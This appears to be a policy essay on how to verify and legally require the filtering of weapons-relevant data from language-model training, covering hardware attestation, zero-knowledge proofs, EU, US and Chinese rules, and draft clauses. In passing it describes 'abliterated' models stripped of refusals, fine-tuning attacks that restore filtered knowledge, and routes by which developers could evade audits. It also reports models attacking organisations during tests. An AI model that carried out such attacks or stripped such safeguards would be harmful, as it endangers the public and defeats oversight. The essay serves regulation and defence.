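- **Side channels.** Timing or power use can reveal secrets inside the protected area. Lee and colleagues, following Nvidia, leave such attacks out of the threats they consider. If the secret is the signing key, the attacker can forge reports.
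- **Physical tampering.** Someone with unlimited time and access can try to open the chip or interfere with its power supply.
- **Outdated or badly configured systems.** A report can include version numbers and whether debugging was on, so a verifier should reject unsafe settings.
- **Faults in the program.** The chip signs an accurate hash of the code even if the code has a bug that skips half the documents.

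A developer could reduce the first two risks by renting machines that a cloud company controls, though the verifier would then have to trust that company too.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a filter, the statement might be that the prover knows a corpus with root *R*, and that running the filter with hash *F* on it gives a corpus with root *R*′. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so. Many systems produce short proofs that anyone can check in under a second.

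To build such a proof, the prover breaks the computation into very many simple equations. It encodes all the intermediate values as a polynomial and commits to that polynomial. Changing a single value changes the polynomial at almost every point, so the verifier can check a few random points instead of repeating the computation.

Proving training takes a lot of computation because the proof must cover a prediction, a calculation of the adjustments and an update of the weights at every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the overhead of several systems. Garg and colleagues built the first practical one in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Policharla, who worked on it, reported in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2024) that the overhead on a 4-gigabyte dataset was about 4,000-fold. The system can also prove statistical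 properties of the dataset. The later systems ZKAudit and Kaizen prove single training steps of image-recognition networks. VeriLoRA, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, proves steps of a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression model | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
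| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on added parameters | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | One test score of a finished model | 13 billion | About 2 minutes, for the main operations only |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a million training steps one after another would take 28 years, even for a model with about 1/50,000 as many parameters as Beam. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *zkDL* that they knew of no earlier training proof that could handle even a million parameters. Their own system handled tens of millions, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Neither of the 13-billion-parameter results covers ordinary training, so they are much less impressive than they look.

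Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only how the finished model scores. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. An auditor without access to the weights could use this to check that a model is bad at predicting text about hazardous biology. However, the developer would see the test texts, and the proof doesn't cover the training data.

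Secure hardware can do something similar. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 in a protected environment designed to keep the model and the test questions private. Neither approach can distinguish a filtered model from one that has been through unlearning.

*ZKPROV* (2025) offers a way to prove that a model was trained on a specific approved dataset without proving the training computation. This avoids most of the computation that a full proof would need, but a filtering claim also needs evidence that no other data influenced the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer by combining records of which datasets were eligible with proofs of which batches and updates the developer used, though it covers only fine-tuning.

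### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think zero-knowledge methods could work for the largest models if the prover checked samples of the computation instead of all of it. They cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and estimate that their own design would add 2 to 10%. Nobody has built the system, and they estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months.

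Before training, the developer would commit to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, its chips would hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. An auditor-controlled device would separately hash the traffic between machines, so that the developer could not fabricate a run. The auditor would then pick steps at random. For each one, the developer would repeat the computation and prove that randomly chosen entries were correct. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the entries is about 1 in 10^20.

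The proposed design would check the rounded arithmetic that GPUs perform. Existing proof systems use exact whole numbers, so their proofs cover a slightly different computation from the one that produced the weights.

Most of the estimated overhead comes from forcing the chips to give repeatable results. That part was 1.6 to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the rest is mainly projected. For a training run costing $100 million, the estimated overhead is $2 million to $10 million. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps of such a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. The design therefore has to rely on random checks, which, like re-running, could miss data hidden in a few steps.

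The proposal includes a check that applies directly to filtering, in which the developer would promise in advance that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the corpus, then prove it on randomly chosen documents. But a public classifier would help people write text that evades it. The sample would also have to be as large as a human inspector's. To show a rate below 5 in 10 million, the classifier would have to run on about 6 million documents inside the proof. Secure hardware could run it on the whole corpus with a few percent overhead compared with an ordinary filter run.

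Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has proved the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to the weights, for a complete language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. If that proves impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Another problem is telling cheating apart from random hardware faults, since a run of this size might have hundreds of faults.

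The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models. The 36 months would therefore produce a proof of concept for a type of model that several leading open-weight developers no longer build, and the authors say that even this depends on coordinated progress.

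### What neither method shows

Even a perfect proof that a filter ran does not show that its policy was right or that its classifier worked. An attestation would be just as valid for a filter that removes only documents about a single virus as for one that covers every serious biological and chemical threat, and the signed counts do not show how many documents the filter should have removed. Specialists still have to judge the policy and the classifier.

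Both methods cover one particular set of weights, not altered copies of it. Users of an open-weight model can detect an altered copy by checking the hash. But the developer of a closed model could train a copy further and serve that version to customers, who never see the weights. Duddu and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the chip signs each answer together with the hash of the model that produced it.

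### What a developer could do now

A developer could attest its filter run with hardware already on sale, use the signed root of the filtered corpus as its training commitment, and let a verifier re-run randomly chosen parts of the training. The hardware would prove that the filter ran, but the evidence linking the filtered corpus to the weights would be weaker because it would come from partial re-runs.

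Attested training looks feasible for small models. O'Brien and colleagues' runs took about 15,600 chip-hours each, or 81 days on one eight-chip machine. Adding Asad and Grunseid's 13% overhead would make it 92 days. A company could therefore attest the training of a small matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models, even if it could not yet do so for its main product.

No developer seems to be doing any of this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was no technical way to check claims about training, so regulators depended on developers' own reports. None of the filtering statements graded earlier mentions an attestation. Anthropic has published research on protected environments, which *PAL*M* cites, but it covers running models, not training them.

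## Making filtering a requirement

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require developers to remove weapons-relevant text from their training data. They require developers to describe some of what they did with the data, although much of that description goes only to regulators. Several voluntary texts go further and list filtering as a safeguard.

### The AI Act

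Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the provider's methods of curating training data, such as cleaning and filtering. A provider that ran a weapons filter therefore has to describe it to the AI Office if asked, even though the annex doesn't mention weapons.

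Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, to test them adversarially and reduce the risks. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among these. Providers can choose their own methods.

An open licence exempts a model from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below that line. Its training run used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and an H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. At that speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 7.6 × 10^24 operations (2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15). The Commission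 can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Unless it does so for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI may not have to document the filter on the model that depends on it most.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to models with systemic risk.

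Measure 5.1 of that chapter lists eight examples of safety mitigations, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data". It illustrates this with data that could give a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that does not match how the model reached its answer. It does not mention weapons. A signatory could cite a weapons filter under this heading or choose other mitigations from the list instead.

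The same measure also requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider releases the model. That condition is a better argument for filtering than the list is. Most of the other familiar examples, such as monitoring inputs and limiting access to vetted users, stop working once anyone can download the weights. Refusal training still works after release but is easy to remove. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, meaning one altered so that it no longer refuses. A search for that term on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. A signatory that wanted to publish the weights of a model with dangerous biological knowledge would struggle to meet Measure 5.1 without changing what the model knows. However, the Code does not say how much fine-tuning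 a mitigation has to withstand.

Measure 4.2 is the closest EU rules come to a condition of release. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office.

Signatories must also report on each model. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe every safety mitigation, explain how it satisfies Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office a copy, normally by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The Office should therefore be able to read about any weapons filter a signatory relies on, including known weaknesses such as leakage. The public generally can't read these reports, because the law protects the confidentiality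 of what the Office receives.

### The public training summary

Even providers of open models have to publish a training summary, but its template has no question about weapons. In section 3.2 of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers are to give a general description of their measures to remove content that is illegal under EU law, such as child abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. EU law counts instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances as terrorist content if their purpose is to help someone commit a terrorist offence. This definition would cover a bomb manual on an extremist site but not a virology paper.

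In Section 3.3, providers can volunteer other information about data processing, but only where it bears on rights that EU law protects. The Commission says that, to protect trade secrets, it left out details of how providers curate their data. Adding a weapons question would therefore change the purpose of the template, which the Commission designed mainly for copyright holders and people whose personal data may be in the corpus. The question would also face a legal difficulty, because the Act requires a summary of the content "used for training" and a filter removes content before use. However, Section 3.2 already has a question about removed material, and a weapons question would fit there. The Commission has said it will review the template in the light of experience.

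Providers have been slow to answer even the existing questions. In August, researchers at Trinity College Dublin reported in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that they had found 39 summaries and assessed 38. They thought another 20 models lacked one. Most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Only one came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

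Some of the faults they found would also undermine a disclosure about filtering. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it did. Google published one document for a whole family of models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention child abuse material.

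The lab's grades measure how well a provider filled in the template, not how safe its data are, and a summary could get a high grade without mentioning weapons. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the 242 checks behind the grades, 17 of which concern data processing.

The number of summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running list, doubled between August and December to 80. The threat of fines explains only part of the increase, since some of it comes from new releases and Microsoft's older Phi models. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have joined MiniMax on the list, which also has 46 models without a summary, including gpt-oss. Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 have a C or C+ for transparency. Astra has a C+ and Claude Opus 5 a C, and both have a D+ for usefulness. The best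 grades went mainly to small or publicly backed European projects such as Pleias and Apertus.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

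The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the Office. The other asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

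OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Commission's requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The immediate concern was that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that current risks lie mainly in cybersecurity but warned that future models could help people develop biological weapons. By mid-October the Commission had not announced any breach or penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. No public account of the requests mentions a weapons filter.

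The Office could ask providers about filtering without a new law. Article 91 lets it request the documentation described in Annex XI, including filtering methods, from any provider required to keep it. It could then publish the number of providers that filter out weapons-relevant data, without naming them. Outsiders can also prompt an inquiry through the complaint and whistleblower tools that, according to Mätzler, the Office has opened. An advisory panel of independent scientists can send the Commission formal alerts, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The law firm also notes that the Commission will not audit the content itself, so a false statement about a filter's recall would probably go undetected unless an employee reported it.

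The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents during testing. Developers filter out weapons data even earlier than that, so a European filtering rule would be safest as a condition for placing a model on the market.

### American guidance and laws

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, has written the most direct guidance. Its first draft, from July 2024, included filtering training data among its example safeguards, according to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends in Practice 5.1 that developers consider safeguards before, during and after training and gather evidence that they work. Practice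 7.1 recommends regular public reports that share, "when possible", the "criteria for data filtering" and the sources of data relevant to misuse. The guidance is voluntary, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

A little-noticed provision of California's AB 2013 could require developers to disclose filtering publicly. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data and why. A weapons filter clearly modifies the data for a purpose, so the summary should mention it. But a developer could write "to improve quality and safety", which is step two on the five-step scale. The summary is still worth reading, along with the EU one, when searching for a developer's statements.

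California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons. The law does not prescribe a method, but a developer that lists filtering in its framework commits itself to filtering. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Inventing a claim to have filtered weapons data could therefore be unlawful, but making a vague claim probably would not be. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

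As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Those bodies could have required filtering for certification. For this bill and any other measure that relies on outside audits, such as Illinois' SB 315, it matters whether auditors may inspect the training corpus or only check whether the company followed its own framework.

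The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Six companies signed it, and compliance is voluntary. An auditor of internal controls would look at filtering only if the company had adopted it as a control.

### Other countries

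China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a national standards committee, is the clearest official statement that developers should filter weapons data. It tells developers to select training data strictly to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The framework is guidance and doesn't specify a filtering method or a test.

Another document by the same committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), gives an example of a measurable rule. Developers should not train on a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful content. To check the corpus, people read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The list of harmful content mainly covers politics, violence, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. The sampling method would not work for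 weapons data, because hazardous documents are too rare to turn up among 4,000 random items.

Britain has no frontier AI statute, so its AI Security Institute can only advise developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses the evidence on filtering and leaves policy decisions to governments.

| Rule or guidance | Filtering weapons data | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Reportable to the AI Office on request, with an exemption for some open models | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI |
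| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Not mentioned, but providers must reduce the risk | Article 55 |
| EU Code of Practice | Suggested without mention of weapons; reportable to the AI Office if used | Measures 5.1 and 7.3 |
| EU training summary | Absent, with an optional field for other processing | Sections 3.2 and 3.3 |
| NIST draft guidance | Suggested, with public reporting "when possible" | Practices 5.1 and 7.1 |
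| California AB 2013 | Publicly reportable as a modification of the data | Summary of training datasets |
| California SB 53 | Not mentioned; binding on a developer that puts it in its framework | Framework and false-statement provisions |
| New York RAISE Act | Not mentioned | Framework duty |
| White House accord | Absent from the reported terms | Outside auditor and internal controls |
| China's governance framework | Suggested, with weapons named | Guidance on training data |

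### Who wants it as a condition of release

People who favour filtering have mostly asked developers to adopt it voluntarily. O'Brien wants large open-weight companies to invest in tamper-resistant models, and the UK institute recommends curating the training data of open-weight models. Neither has set out a legal requirement. The Chinese framework comes closer to one because it is addressed to every developer and lists the weapons, but it carries no penalty.

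The political argument has been about whether to allow open weights at all. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, CBS News reports. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that open weights were at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

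A filtering requirement is a possible compromise between these positions. It would let companies keep publishing capable models, but without one kind of knowledge that they cannot control after release. It helps little with cyber defence, the companies' main example, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. It suits biology better, since few people who download a general-purpose model need help troubleshooting work with dangerous viruses.

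### Three forms of rule

Legislators could require developers to filter training data, to report whether they filtered it, or to show that the finished model lacks the dangerous ability. The draft clauses below are starting points. "Covered model" means a model that meets whatever size or capability threshold the law adopts.

**Require the filter**

> A provider shall not publish the weights of a covered model unless it has removed the material listed in the Schedule from the data used at every stage of training. An accredited assessor shall confirm that the filter caught at least 90% of that material for each type of weapon, using documents the assessor found without the provider's filter.

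The clause sets a minimum for recall because assessors can check recall with fairly little reading. Suppose the true recall is 95% and the assessor has to show, with 95% confidence, that it exceeds 90%. By the standard formula for comparing a proportion with a fixed limit, the assessor needs

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 1.282 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05]² ≈ 240

confirmed hazardous documents for each type of weapon to have a 90% chance of passing the filter. Even with a search tool as imprecise as the one OpenMined used for influenza, specialists would read only about 1,150 documents per type. A limit on leakage would be much harder to enforce, because checking it could take millions of readings.

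A developer could evade the clause by starting from another company's unfiltered model and filtering only the data it adds. It could also train on answers written by an unfiltered model, or add hazardous text after the assessor has left. To close the first two routes, the law should cover any earlier model whose weights or outputs went into the new one. To detect the third, the developer would have to commit to a record of its training, and the assessor would have to check that record by re-running training steps. No regulator yet uses this method, and it can miss a few altered steps. Government specialists should write the Schedule, because a provider could define the hazardous material too narrowly.

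**Require a report**

> A provider shall publish, with each covered model, a statement of whether it removed weapons-relevant material from the training data. If it did, the statement shall include the filtering policy, the filter's coverage and measured accuracy, and the share of data removed. The statement shall describe what the provider did for that model, not what it may do.

This is the easiest rule to adopt, and developers have no technical reason to refuse. They can comply by saying that they don't filter, or by writing "not measured" for any figure they don't have. The rule would legally require them to say plainly whether they filter. In the documents graded earlier, none of the three closed developers does so for its latest models.

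The EU training summaries show how developers would evade a filtering requirement. They would publish late, hide the page, cover several models with one text, or describe the filter so generally that no one could contradict it. A regulator can deal with most of this without access to the corpus by rejecting incomplete answers. A precise but false figure is much harder to catch. Liability for false statements, as in SB 53, would help because employees know the truth and some might report it.

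**Require proof that the model lacks the ability**

> A provider shall not publish the weights of a covered model unless an accredited assessor finds that the model scores below the regulator's limit on tests of weapons-relevant ability. The assessor shall test the model both as supplied and after further training on relevant text, up to the computing budget set by the regulator.

This clause allows the provider to use filtering, gradient routing or a future method. It also addresses the legislator's concern, which is what the model can do, and it would cover cases where a filter ran properly but its policy was too narrow.

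The rule's effect depends heavily on the attack budget the regulator sets. Repeating O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a model the size of Beam might cost about $3,600 in computing time. If the budget is far below that, a model with badly hidden knowledge could pass. If it is $100,000, which a serious group could afford, possibly no capable model would pass, and the rule would amount to the ban that the 70 companies oppose. The choice of permitted score matters just as much. If that score rose with the abilities of models already released, it would eventually permit anything, so the regulator should fix it in absolute terms and change it only after consulting specialists.

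Providers could also evade this clause by filtering only the topics in the tests. Secret tests reduce that risk, but the regulator would have to keep them out of every developer's training data. The assessor needs hazardous text for the fine-tuning, so few organisations could do the work safely. The clause also applies only after pretraining, so a provider that fails has already paid for that stage and will press hard for an exception.

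The reporting requirement suits all large models, open or closed, because it costs little and would show how common filtering is. A release condition is also justified for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded file. The best condition would probably let a provider either meet the recall minimum or pass the ability test. Most would choose the filter because they can plan for it before they spend money on training, but a provider with a better method could take the test. A filter could meet the recall minimum and still leave a model with dangerous knowledge, so the regulator should keep the power to test any model and block its release.

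### The objections

Wei's argument that broad filters harm biology and chemistry applies to any mandate, and a broad Schedule would make the harm worse. The Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this precision takes more technical work. Restricting the mandate to models whose weights are published removes much of the objection, because a company could still offer an unfiltered model to vetted scientists through a monitored service.

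Some researchers would still lose out. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company needs a model it can run on its own computers, and so does a laboratory in a country where the service is unavailable. The law could let a provider give them the complete weights under a contract with security conditions, though each extra copy would add a risk of theft.

The compute threshold would exempt most small developers. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so O'Brien and colleagues' model, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/440 of the EU's threshold. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, though they warned that the fixed threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. A larger start-up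 could still fall under the rule, and its main cost would be specialists' time. Governments could reduce that cost by paying for the Schedule and a labelled test set and lending both to developers.

A rule aimed at providers would also miss a person who restored the missing knowledge to a filtered model and posted the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using at least a third as much computation as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Criminal law on helping others make weapons might apply, and hosting sites could remove the file, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

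**Foreign releases.** A country can require filtering only from companies that want to do business there. The EU still has considerable reach, because a foreign provider that sells there needs a local representative and can face the same fines. The number of Chinese providers on the AI Accountability Lab's list rose from one to four, which suggests that a European paperwork requirement can influence companies far away. The lab lists neither a published nor a missing summary for Moonshot, Alibaba or Xiaomi.

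Even with perfect compliance in Europe, a company elsewhere could still publish an unfiltered model that Europeans could download. If that model were as capable as the filtered ones, the rule would prevent little misuse and would mainly put the companies that obeyed it at a disadvantage. This is the strongest reason to pair any national mandate with an agreement among the few countries whose companies publish the most capable weights. Such an agreement may be easier to reach on weapons data than on most questions in AI policy, since a Chinese standards committee has already endorsed the principle of filtering.

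A law that named today's keyword list and classifier would soon be out of date. If O'Brien is right that filtering will stop working as models improve, a mandate could give false comfort just as the risk grows. Legislators can reduce this danger by putting the goal in the statute and the technical requirements in a code that regulators can amend quickly. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and asked the AI Office to set up a foresight unit to follow developments at the frontier. A recall minimum would also need regular review, because the weapons data that slips through a filter may be harmless in a small model but enough for a much larger one to learn from.
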